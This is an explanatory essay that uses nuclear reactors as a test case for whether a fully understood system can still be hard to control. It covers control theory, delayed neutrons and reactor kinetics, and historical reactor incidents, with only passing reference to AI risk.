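# Can a fully understood system still be hard to control? Nuclear reactors as a test case

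## The question and the parts of a reactor

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction of splitting atomic nuclei at a controlled rate and carries away the heat, usually to generate electricity. Some 440 operating commercial reactors supply about 9% of the world's electricity. Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later. Accidents still happened at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Many people conclude from this that understanding a technology is not enough to control it, and some of them apply the lesson to artificial intelligence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) states the usual premise, that reactors rest on well-understood theoretical principles and accidents still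 happen.

For reactors to show that a fully understood system can still be hard to control, people must fully understand them, and they must in fact be hard to control. Neither is obvious. If engineers lacked relevant knowledge before an accident, the accident is evidence of the harm ignorance can do, and little evidence about the limits of understanding. And if most reactors run within their limits for decades, while the accidents come from a few plants whose owners neglected known remedies, then "hard to control" is the wrong description of reactors. An accident supports the claim only if the people in charge had the knowledge they needed and still lost control.

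### What it means to understand a reactor

To apply that test one has to say what "understanding" is, and the word covers several things that can come apart.

Component understanding is knowledge of the laws that govern each part of a system. For reactors, this knowledge is about as good as any in engineering. Physicists have measured how readily the nuclei of fuel, water and steel absorb neutrons of different speeds, and engineers know a great deal about how water boils, how metal tubes swell and how pumps wear. When Hendrycks and colleagues call the "theoretical principles" of reactors well understood, they are describing this kind of knowledge.

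System understanding is more demanding because it means having a model that predicts how the whole plant behaves, in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. Nuclear engineers have such models and call them system codes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, defines a system code in its 2022 glossary as a computer model that can simulate how a complex system such as a power plant behaves while conditions change. The code combines equations for water flow, neutrons and heat transfer with special models of pumps and other equipment, and it usually simulates the plant's control logic too.

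These models have limits. Engineers validate a system code by comparing its output with experiments on the important phenomena they expect to occur, so they have no experiments for phenomena that nobody expects. The IAEA also warns, in discussing uncertainty from incomplete knowledge, that a model of even a fairly simple problem may leave out aspects its makers thought unimportant. Designers also deliberately leave some accidents out of full consideration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Full-Text Glossary* describes "beyond design-basis accidents" as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts do study such sequences to learn what a design can withstand. Still, system understanding is a matter of degree, and it tends to be better near normal operation, where there is the most experience to check it against,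 than in accident conditions.

State knowledge is knowing the system's current condition, such as which valves are open, how much water covers the fuel and how hot the fuel is. No model can supply this knowledge, because a model needs the present state as its starting point. The IAEA's design standard for nuclear power plants (2012) therefore requires every plant to have means of monitoring its status. Some plants also use a "risk monitor", a tool that calculates the risk of an accident from moment to moment, taking account of equipment out of service for repair or testing. The tool relies on the known status of the equipment, so if staff have recorded a valve as open when it is shut, it calculates the risk as if the valve were open.

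The claim that "we understand reactors" may be true of a designer and false of the person on the night shift. The design is usually the work of several organisations: an engineering firm, the company that sells the reactor, the makers of the large components, and the designers of the electrical systems. According to the IAEA, a company takes on the prime responsibility for a plant's safety when it applies for permission to build or run it, while the designers still hold the detailed knowledge of the design. Much of that knowledge passes to the operating company later, in manuals and safety reports, so the operator's understanding depends on how good the handover was. The regulator is a separate party and judges the design largely from what the applicant submits.

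Knowledge also has to travel in the other direction, from the plants where something odd has happened to the people who design and run the others. In the foreword to IAEA (1992), the agency's second report on Chernobyl, the Director General listed a lack of feedback of operating experience among the general problems of Soviet nuclear plants. So when an inquiry finds that a dangerous effect "was known", it matters a good deal which people knew about it.

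### Control and emergent behaviour

Control is the ability to bring a system into a wanted condition and keep it there with the means at hand. A cook controls an oven by setting the dial to 180 °C, and a thermostat then keeps the temperature near that mark by switching the heating on and off. The cook can do this without knowing any thermodynamics, so control is possible with very little understanding. The reactor case seems to offer the reverse, plenty of understanding and too little control. Control also depends on the means available. If the thermostat breaks, the cook knows as much about ovens as before but can no longer hold the temperature. Control theory distinguishes observability, whether measurements reveal a system's internal state, from controllability, whether the available inputs can move it to any wanted state.

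Control also comes in degrees, and how much is needed depends on the purpose. An oven that drifts by ten degrees is controlled well enough for a stew but perhaps not for a soufflé. For reactors, the IAEA asks designers to make the likelihood of a serious radiological accident "extremely low", and it acknowledges in the same standard that some possibility of an accident will remain. By that measure, a single accident does not show that reactors are hard to control. To judge that, one would need to know how often accidents happen and whether better use of existing knowledge would have prevented them.

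Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and belongs to no single part. For example, a traffic jam can form on a motorway without a crash or roadworks. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the cars stand still. The jam can travel backwards along the road while every car in it is trying to go forwards, and taking each car apart would reveal nothing that corresponds to the jam.

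Behaviour can be emergent and still be explainable. Engineers can model emergent traffic jams, and physicists routinely calculate the steady chain reaction in a reactor, which is emergent because no single nucleus sustains it. But inspecting the parts one at a time will not reveal emergent behaviour, so somebody has to model or test the whole system, and has to think of which conditions to try.

### The chain reaction

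Most reactors burn the isotope uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. These fission products fly apart and heat the material around them. Weight for weight, uranium-235 yields roughly three million times as much energy as coal. The split also releases new neutrons, on average 2.42 when a slow neutron causes it, according to *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, so the reaction can continue by itself.

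Whether it does continue depends on how many neutrons go astray. Some leak out of the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. Others end up in materials that do not split. A worked example from DOE traces 1,000 neutrons through one generation in a reactor at steady power:

| What happens | Change | Neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases fast neutrons | | 1,000 |
| Some of them split further nuclei while still fast | +40 | 1,040 |
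| Fast neutrons leak out of the core | −140 | 900 |
| Nuclei capture neutrons that are slowing down | −180 | 720 |
| Slow neutrons leak out of the core | −100 | 620 |
| Materials other than fuel absorb slow neutrons | −125 | 495 |
| The fuel absorbs the rest and releases new neutrons | 2.02 for each one absorbed | 1,000 |

Uranium-238, the heavier isotope, makes up most of the fuel and accounts for most of the neutron captures during slowing down. The yield in the last row is 2.02 rather than 2.42 because some of the neutrons that the fuel absorbs do not cause fission.

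The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Here 1,000 neutrons have produced 1,000 successors, so k is exactly 1. Engineers call a reactor in this condition critical, which means only that the reaction is steady. The number of neutrons grows with each generation when k is above 1 (supercritical) and shrinks when k is below 1 (subcritical).

The balance is a fine one. Suppose that the materials other than fuel absorb 124 neutrons in this example where they used to absorb 125. Then 496 reach the fuel, they give rise to about 1,002 new ones, and k is 1.002. After n generations an initial population N₀ has become

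N = N₀ × kⁿ

and for k = 1.002 DOE calculates that 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations. After 500 generations the same formula gives about 2,700. One neutron in the original thousand has made the difference between a steady reactor and one whose power nearly triples. How much time those 500 generations take depends largely on delayed neutrons, the under 1% of fission neutrons that appear seconds to minutes late.

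Since the interesting values of k all lie so close to 1, engineers prefer to work with reactivity, which measures how far k is from 1:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

A steady reactor has a reactivity of zero. For k = 1.002 it is about +0.002, and for k = 0.998 about −0.002. Anything that changes the neutron balance, such as moving a control rod or a rise in temperature, adds or removes reactivity.

The value of k determines how a reactor's power changes, not how high it is, so a reactor running steadily has a k of 1 at a tenth of full power and at full power. To raise the output, operators let k rise slightly above 1, wait while the power climbs, and bring k back to 1 at the new level. The value of k depends on the whole assembly, including its size, shape, temperature and contents at that moment. For example, a larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through leakage, so the same uranium that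 sustains a reaction in a large core may be unable to do so in a small one.

### From the fuel to the turbine

In most power reactors, the fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes. The tube wall, or cladding, keeps the coolant from corroding the fuel and keeps radioactive fission products out of the coolant. A moderator, such as water or graphite, surrounds the fuel. Its light atoms slow down the neutrons that collide with them, which makes the neutrons much more likely to split uranium-235. A coolant, usually water, flows past the fuel and carries off the heat.

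Control rods contain a substance such as boron that absorbs neutrons strongly. Pushing them further into the core lowers k, and pulling them out raises it. The NRC's *Nuclear Power for Electrical Generation* describes how, in a pressurised-water reactor, each set of rods hangs from a drive shaft and slides in guide tubes built into the fuel bundles. A scram is the emergency shutdown of the chain reaction, usually by inserting the control rods rapidly. An operator can order it, or the protection system can trigger it automatically.

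The rest of the plant is much like a coal-fired station. Heat from the core turns water into steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. A condenser then cools the spent steam back into water, and pumps return it to be heated again. Reactor types differ mainly in how heat gets from the fuel to the steam and in which material serves as the moderator.

About 70% of commercial reactors are pressurised-water reactors. The water in the core is both coolant and moderator, and high pressure keeps it liquid at around 315 °C. It circulates in a closed primary system and gives up its heat in a steam generator. According to the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Systems*, a secondary system begins there and supplies steam to the turbine.

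In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, without a second circuit. Water is again both coolant and moderator. The control rods enter from below, whereas in a pressurised-water reactor they drop in from above.

The Soviet RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl, has the same basic steam cycle as a boiling-water reactor. But its core is a stack of graphite about 7 m high and 12 m across, with holes for 1,661 fuel channels and 211 control rods, by the Hong Kong Observatory's figures. Water flows through each channel separately, boils there and leaves at about 290 °C, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. The graphite is the moderator, so it keeps slowing neutrons even where the water has turned to steam.

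### What control of a reactor requires

For all these types, control means more than keeping k at 1. The IAEA requires a plant's designers to ensure three functions. The first is control of reactivity, which in practice means holding the power where the operators want it and being able to shut the reaction down. The second is removing heat from the reactor and from the store where used fuel is kept cool. The third is confining the radioactive material, shielding people from its radiation and limiting any release. Course slides from Tokai University (2025) on the revised edition of the IAEA standard list the same three functions.

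The requirement applies in all plant states, including shutdown and accidents. A reactor can be out of control even when it is subcritical and every rod is fully inserted. A scram controls reactivity by ending the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products already in the fuel are still radioactive and keep giving off heat. If nothing removes that heat, the cladding fails and the material inside it begins to escape.

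## Why knowing a system's laws does not guarantee control of it

To control a system, a person or machine must repeatedly measure it, estimate its state from the measurements, decide what to do, act, and wait for the effect to show. Knowing the system's laws helps with the estimate and the decision, but it does not speed up the instruments, strengthen the actuators (the motors, valves and other devices that carry out a decision) or shorten the wait.

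Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, describes such a loop in the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose because an unstable aircraft can fly more efficiently. If the nose rose a little, the lift pushed it up further, and in some conditions the deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measured the motion, computers sampled the readings 80 times a second, and hydraulic rams moved the control surfaces. The air took about a hundredth of a second to respond. The fuselage also bent, by an amount that varied with fuel and manoeuvres. Stein estimated that the computers and the bending fuselage set the tightest limit, so engineers could rely on the loop only for motions up to about six cycles a second. Perfect equations of flight would not have raised this limit, because they would not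 have made the computers faster or the fuselage stiffer.

### Limited strength and delay

The simplest unstable system has one variable and one input:

dx/dt = ax + u

In the equation dx/dt = ax + u, x is the distance from the wanted condition, a is a positive growth rate and u is the controller's action. Sala's teaching example, *Unstable 1st order system (bioreactor)*, uses this equation with a = 0.4 to describe the amount of living material in a tank near an unstable balance point. Without control, u is zero and x grows as e^(at). The obvious remedy is proportional feedback, u = −Kx, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. The equation becomes dx/dt = (a − K)x, and x shrinks to zero whenever K is larger than a. Control is therefore easy if the controller has unlimited strength and instant information.

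If u cannot exceed some size U in either direction, the controller cannot reduce x once x reaches U/a, because the system's own push, ax, is then at least as large as U. At exactly U/a, full effort only holds x where it is. With a = 0.5 per second and U = 10, this limit is 20. From x = 19, full effort brings the system back to zero in six seconds. From x = 21, even full effort, which is the best any policy can do, leaves x at about 40 after six seconds and still accelerating.

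Acting late has a similar effect. A deviation of 13 is well inside the limit, but if the controller does nothing for one second, the deviation grows to 21.4, which is too large for the controller to correct.

Stein points out that the same holds for limits on how fast an actuator can move. The Saab JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached such limits. Saab redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. The next redesign worked. It is debatable whether these crashes show a loss of control despite understanding. The engineers had the equations of flight, but their first fix failed, which suggests that they could not yet predict how the software and the control surfaces would behave together at those limits.

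A controller also reacts to errors in its measurements, so limited actuator strength can matter even without a large disturbance. *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) shows that stabilising an unstable system may be impossible if noise or disturbances require more input than the actuators can supply.

Delay sets a limit of its own, even for a controller of unlimited strength. Suppose that proportional feedback acts on what x was a time T ago, so that u = −Kx(t − T). If K is too small, the push cannot outpace the growth. If it is too large, the controller goes on pushing after x has already turned round, and each overshoot is bigger than the last. Between recovery and runaway lies a boundary where x swings back and forth at constant size with some frequency ω. Putting such a swing into the equation gives a = K cos ωT and ω = K sin ωT, and dividing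 one by the other gives

aT = ωT / tan ωT

At the first such boundary ωT lies between zero and a right angle, where the tangent of an angle always exceeds the angle itself, so aT is below 1. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the system only if aT < 1, whatever the gain K. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) gives the longest tolerable delay for each gain as arccos(a/K) / √(K² − a²). For a = 0.5 per second, the absolute limit is two seconds, and a stronger response makes matters worse:

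| Gain K (per second) | Longest tolerable delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.97 |
| 0.6 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.30 |

This limit applies only to a particular kind of controller, and knowing the system's laws can help overcome it. A controller that has the exact equation and a record of its own past inputs can calculate the present x from the old measurement and act on that value. Middleton and Miller (2007) report that time-varying feedback can tolerate arbitrarily long delays in a linear unstable system, whereas fixed state feedback cannot. But by the time the controller uses the old measurement, any error in it has grown by a factor of e^(aT), which for a = 0.5 is 2.7 after two seconds and 148 after ten. If the actuators are also weak, an error of that size may be too large for the controller to correct.

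According to Stein, a stick of length L balanced on the hand falls away from the vertical at a growth rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. The rate is about 3 per second for a metre stick and about 10 for a ten-centimetre stick. The stick's equation is a little more complicated than dx/dt = ax + u, so the limit aT < 1 does not apply exactly, but 1/a still gives the time scale, which is about a third of a second for the long stick and a tenth for the short one. People take about a fifth of a second to react, so the short stick is much harder to balance, even for someone who knows the equation.

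People can balance a stick better than a simple delay limit suggests. *Balancing with Noise and Delay* reports that over 98% of a stick-balancer's corrections come at intervals shorter than the estimated nerve delay, and that the pattern of eventual falls fits a system with no stable balance point. The balancer apparently delays the fall without ever making the stick stable, which is enough control for some purposes.

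In the X-29, the growth rate was 6 per second and the control loop was effective up to about 40 radians per second, a ratio of less than seven. Stein recommends at least ten. His advice is based on a law found by the engineer Hendrik Bode, which states that a feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and that the total amplification is larger for more unstable systems. Stein used this law to calculate that the best practicable design would have a phase margin of about 35 degrees, compared with the military standard of 45. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate before it oscillates. Several teams tried to find a design that met the standard, but none did. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident, which shows that a system can fall short of what its engineers would like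 and still be controllable enough to use.

### What the measurements show and what the inputs reach

Stick balancing also shows that control depends on measurement. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) calculates that watching a lower point on a stick makes balancing much harder, even though the stick and the hand are unchanged. It is harder even than balancing a shorter stick while watching its tip.

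In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave exact tests for whether measurements and inputs are sufficient in principle. They apply to linear systems, which have the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x is now a list of n variables, u the inputs and y the measurements. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, B how the inputs enter and C what the instruments pick up. The system is controllable, meaning that some input will take it from any state to any other in finite time, exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. In other words, the pushes that the inputs give directly, together with those they give through the system's own workings, must cover every direction in which the state can move. It is observable exactly when C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ stacked on top of one another have rank n.

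Take two variables and a single gauge:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = 0.5x₂ + u
y = x₁

A system with two variables and one input is controllable if B and AB are not multiples of each other. Here B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, 0.5), so the system is controllable. It is not observable, because C = (1, 0) and CA = (−1, 0) are multiples of each other. The variable x₂ never affects the gauge, directly or through x₁. If x₁ and u are zero and x₂ starts at 0.01, then after 20 seconds x₂ is 220, and the gauge has read zero throughout. The person at the gauge may know both equations perfectly but still lacks knowledge of the system's state.

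An unmeasured variable can sometimes be calculated without adding a gauge. If the single gauge reads the sum, y = x₁ + x₂, then CA = (−1, 0.5) and the system is observable. The two variables change at different rates, so the history of the sum is enough to tell them apart, which gives x₂ = (y + dy/dt − 2u)/1.5. This calculation requires knowing the system's equations. Understanding a system can therefore make up for a missing instrument, provided that the readings from the existing instruments depend on the unmeasured variable.

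The opposite defect occurs if the input enters only the equation for x₁. Then B = (1, 0) and AB = (−1, 0), so no input can stop x₂ from growing, even if a gauge measures it. In a reactor, a shut valve can similarly keep operators from adding water, and a misleading instrument can hide a loss of coolant.

A system can pass Kalman's tests for controllability and observability and still be hard to control. The system dx/dt = ax + u is formally controllable for any value of a, because the definition sets no limit on the input u. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, adds that being able to reach a state does not mean being able to stay there. The route to a nearby state may also be long. In Motter's example, dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = x₁, so x₂ can fall only while x₁ is negative. If x₁ starts positive and must finish positive, the controller can lower x₂ even slightly only by making x₁ negative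 and then positive again. In a network with a few hundred variables and only a few inputs, such detours multiply until no computer can reliably calculate the required input, even though the network passes the controllability test. In his introduction to Stein's lecture, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recalled young colleagues who had believed that "controllability and observability were the only things that mattered".

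### Chaos

In a chaotic system small differences grow until they are as large as the system's whole range of behaviour, so exact laws do not allow long-range prediction. The Hénon map, a standard example, consists of two lines of arithmetic repeated over and over:

xₙ₊₁ = A − xₙ² + 0.3yₙ, yₙ₊₁ = xₙ

With A = 1.4, the map has a fixed point at x = y ≈ 0.884, where a system stays if it starts exactly there. Close to this point, each step multiplies a deviation in the unstable direction by about −1.92. A deviation of one millionth therefore grows to about a half within 20 steps, and measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps. The growth rate varies elsewhere, but errors still grow on average.

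*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that a chaotic system can be controlled with small changes in a single parameter, such as A in the Hénon map. The path of a chaotic system passes close to infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The method picks one of these orbits and holds the system to it. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen orbit, then changes the parameter just enough that the next step lands on the line along which the system approaches the orbit by itself. It repeats the correction as errors appear. Within the year, experimenters had done this with a physical system and switched it between orbits at will.

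The controller can work without the equations. A record of one measured quantity is enough to locate the orbit, find the directions in which nearby paths approach and leave it, and determine how the orbit shifts when the parameter changes. The controller measures again after every step, so it only needs to predict the next step roughly. Being unable to predict a system's distant future is therefore poor evidence that the system cannot be controlled.

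The method can select only among orbits that the system already has. The smaller the permitted change in the parameter, the longer the average wait for the system to come near the chosen orbit. By Ott and colleagues' formula, halving the permitted change in the Hénon map makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. In their simulations with random noise, the system stayed near the chosen point but occasionally burst away and had to be brought under control again. Some systems also change faster than a controller can measure and respond. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead.

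### Control without understanding

A household thermostat can control temperature without a model of the house, the weather or the boiler because a house is easy to control. Without heating, the house drifts towards the outdoor temperature rather than warming or cooling without limit. The heater always raises the temperature, and a delay of a few minutes changes it by a degree at most. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, the same thermostat would turn the heating on when the house was warm and off when it was cold.

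Engineers have often controlled systems before they had a theory of how the control worked. Steam engines ran for decades with spinning-ball governors, which closed the steam valve as the engine sped up, before the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1868 when such a device would be stable. This was possible because feedback corrects errors even when nobody knows their cause. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists making good systems from bad components among the benefits of feedback. Its listed drawbacks are that feedback can cause instability and that it carries measurement noise into the system. AI developers likewise shape much of a model's behaviour through training without being able to explain its internal workings.

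Understanding a system is not enough to control it, and is not always necessary. It matters most when the system is unstable, slow to show the effect of an action, or partly hidden. Trial and error may then be too slow or too dangerous, so control has to rely partly on a model.

### From the laws to the whole

All the small systems so far had equations describing the whole system. Real systems often do not, and a person may understand the components without understanding the system. In his essay *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that one can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

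Anderson's opening example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen passes through the base by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is heavier, does the same at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, the idea of inversion no longer makes sense. The same laws govern all these molecules, but at some size a description of the molecule has to include a fixed shape, either left-handed or right-handed. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, was harder to foresee. Anderson notes that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed for thirty years before they explained it.

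Motter goes further and defines a complex system as one whose collective behaviour nobody can anticipate from the properties of its parts, "not even in principle". Motter's example, that carbon atoms can form either graphite or diamond, supports only the weaker claim that anticipating collective behaviour requires knowing how the atoms are arranged and how they interact, as well as what each is like alone.

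Emergence therefore makes control harder even before the limits of strength, delay and measurement apply, because people may lack the right model of the whole system and not know it. This difficulty is smaller for reactors than for superconductors, which nobody designed. Engineers choose how a reactor's parts fit together and can test the assembly. A missing explanation also does not always prevent control. Physicists could switch superconductivity on and off, by changing the temperature or applying a magnetic field, decades before they could explain it.

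### Does understanding already include control?

A philosopher might object that calling a system understood but not controllable is close to a contradiction. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that explanatory relationships are ones we could in principle use for manipulation and control. Explaining a storm means knowing what would have to be different for it not to occur. A falling barometer reading predicts storms very well, but fixing the needle in place would not change the weather, so the reading does not explain the storm, while air pressure does. On this view, people who do not know how their interventions would affect a system do not understand it.

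The phrase "in principle" matters because Woodward says explicitly that nobody has to be able to carry out the manipulation, as long as the relationship correctly describes what would happen if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of the moon and the tides. We can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would differ if the moon's pull were different, and this is enough for the pull to count as their cause, although nobody can adjust it. The system dx/dt = ax + u is a simpler example. With a = 0.5, x = 21 and an actuator limit of U = 10, anyone who knows the equation can work out that an input of −11 would bring the system back. They understand the system fully in Woodward's sense, but their actuator cannot supply that input.

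On Woodward's account, understanding can also be limited in range, because a relationship can hold under some interventions and break down under others. This fits engineers' models of a reactor, which are better near normal operation than in an accident. The level of description matters too. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that early versions of the theory can explain why a coarse explanation is ever better than a detailed physical one. The reason is fairly plain for somebody in a control room, who can act on a fact about water level but not on the positions of the water molecules.

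The objection does not defeat the claim about reactors, but the claim must be stated more carefully. People can know what every relevant intervention would do and still be unable to choose and carry one out in time using what they can measure. The one-variable system shows that this is possible. The objection also makes the test for accidents stricter, because operators who press a button without knowing what it will do in the plant's present state lack understanding in Woodward's sense.

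## Delayed neutrons and the time available to act

In a water-moderated reactor, most neutrons cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second of being released. If all of them did, power could multiply many times over before a motor began to move a control rod. People can control reactors because a small minority of neutrons arrive seconds late.

### Where the delay comes from

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, more than 99% of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from certain fission products, known as precursors, which release them later as they decay. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* sorts the precursors into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. The delayed fraction of all fission neutrons, written β, is 0.0065.

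On average a delayed neutron appears 12.5 seconds after the fission that led to it. In DOE's worked example a prompt neutron takes 0.00005 seconds to produce its successors, so the average generation time is

(0.9935 × 0.00005 s) + (0.0065 × 12.5 s) ≈ 0.0813 s

Almost all of this average generation time comes from the delayed neutrons, which make it about 1,600 times longer. At k = 1.002, power nearly triples in 500 generations, which would take 0.025 seconds with prompt neutrons alone but takes about 40 seconds with delayed neutrons included.

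The reactor period is the time in which power changes by a factor of e, about 2.718, as DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* defines it. For k close to 1, it is roughly the generation time divided by k − 1. For k = 1.001 this gives

prompt neutrons alone: 0.00005 s / 0.001 = 0.05 s

with delayed neutrons: 0.0813 s / 0.001 ≈ 81 s

With a period of 0.05 seconds, power would grow 55-fold before a person could react, and nearly 500 million-fold in one second. With a period of 81 seconds, power takes almost a minute to double, which leaves time to read a dial, think and move a rod.

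### The kinetics equations

The average generation time is a shortcut that works only when k is very close to 1. For larger changes engineers use the point-kinetics equations, which *A Taylor series solution of the reactor point kinetics equations* (2010) gives in this form:

dN/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) N + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ/Λ) N − λᵢCᵢ

N is the number of neutrons, which is proportional to power, and ρ is the reactivity. Λ is the prompt generation time, 0.00005 seconds in DOE's example. Cᵢ is the number of precursor nuclei in group i, βᵢ is that group's share of the neutrons, and λᵢ is the rate at which its nuclei decay. In the second equation, fission creates precursors in proportion to N, and decay removes them.

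In the first equation, the term with ρ − β describes the effect of prompt neutrons alone. When ρ is below β, this term is negative, so without delayed neutrons the reaction would die out within a fraction of a second. The sum at the end is the supply of delayed neutrons, which keeps the reaction going. The reaction can therefore grow no faster than the precursors build up and decay.

The model is called "point" kinetics because it treats the reactor as a single point. This works well for small, tightly coupled reactors. In a very large core, power may rise in one region while it falls in another, and a single N cannot represent that.

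To find the period, suppose that N and every Cᵢ grow together as e^(ωt), where ω is 1 divided by the period. Substituting this into the equations gives the inhour relation, which *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012) derives step by step:

ρ = ω (Λ + Σ βᵢ/(ω + λᵢ))

"Inhour" is short for "inverse hour", a unit of reactivity that gives a period of one hour. When growth is slow, ω is small and each term of the sum is close to βᵢ/λᵢ, a group's share multiplied by its average delay. These terms add up to about 0.08 seconds, and Λ hardly matters. When growth is fast, ω is much larger than the decay rates. The precursors then decay too slowly to keep up with the growth, and the sum shrinks until Λ determines the growth rate.

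Solving the relation with DOE's six groups and Λ = 0.00005 seconds gives these periods:

| Reactivity | Period with delayed neutrons | Period if all neutrons were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 136 s | 0.1 s |
| 0.001 | 55 s | 0.05 s |
| 0.002 | 17 s | 0.025 s |
| 0.004 | 3 s | 0.013 s |
| 0.005 | 1.2 s | 0.010 s |
| 0.006 | 0.33 s | 0.008 s |
| 0.0065 | 0.15 s | 0.008 s |
| 0.008 | 0.03 s | 0.006 s |

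At a reactivity of 0.001 the period is 55 seconds rather than 81, because in a growing reaction the slowest-decaying precursors lag behind and contribute less than their share of neutrons. If the reactivity appears suddenly, power first jumps by a factor of β/(β − ρ), about 1.18 here, and then rises slowly.

When ρ reaches β, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the reactor is prompt critical. For uranium-235 this happens at k ≈ 1.0065. Beyond that point the period is roughly Λ/(ρ − β), and the delayed neutrons hardly slow the growth. But the growth is too fast for an operator to respond even at reactivities well below β. At a reactivity of 0.005 the period is close to one second, and safety rods may take longer than that to go in.

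Delayed neutrons also slow the fall in power. After a scram, power drops sharply and then fades with a period of about 80 seconds. The slowest-decaying group of precursors sets this period, so adding more rods does not shorten it.

The value 0.0065 is a physical property of uranium-235, determined by which fission products it yields and how they decay. For plutonium-239, DOE gives 0.0021, so a reactor fueled only with plutonium-239 would have about a third of the margin. Uranium fuel builds up plutonium as it burns, so the margin usually narrows as a core ages. Engineers therefore calculate β for each reactor. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), which describes a computer model of a research reactor, gives 0.0075 for that reactor and treats k − 1 < β as a strict limit.

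### Past prompt critical

Physicists sometimes cross this limit on purpose. They can still control the reaction past prompt critical, but the control has to be designed in advance. According to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), they first had enough enriched uranium in early 1945 to test a chain reaction running on prompt neutrons alone. In that experiment, called Dragon, a slug of uranium compound fell through a hole in a larger assembly, which was prompt critical only while the slug was passing. Gravity removed the slug, so the experimenters did not have to react. Later laboratories built machines that routinely produce short bursts of this kind.

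An accident in France shows how little people can do once such a surge has begun. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964) describes the accident, which happened on 15 March 1960 at Alizé, a research reactor near Paris meant to run at 1 to 100 watts. An experimenter working alone raised the control rods to positions he had calculated beforehand, but one rod came all the way out instead of part of the way, for reasons that never became clear. Someone had switched off the safety circuit that reacts to a short period, and the one that reacts to high power did not work either. Power reached nearly 10 megawatts in about half a second, before the heating of the fuel stopped the rise. The first warning came from instruments on a neighbouring reactor, and the staff shut Alizé down about 70 seconds after the peak. There was little or no damage.

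### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor, a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into them, went critical on 2 December 1942 in a racquets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The physicist Enrico Fermi directed the work. According to Scientific American, Fermi and his colleagues Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner had seen immediately that delayed neutrons would matter for control.

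Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, explains how the team predicted when the pile would become critical. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile that is still too small multiplies them by a limited amount. Each night the team left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured the radioactivity that the neutrons had produced in it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. The result fell steadily as the pile grew, from 390 at layer 15 to 178 at layer 33, 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54. It would have stayed the same if the material had only just been capable of sustaining a reaction in a pile of infinite size. A result of zero would mean that the activity had become infinite and the pile critical. A straight line through the last measurements reaches zero at about layer 56.

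The builders put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the pile reached critical size. They took the strips out once a day, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical. They stopped building at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

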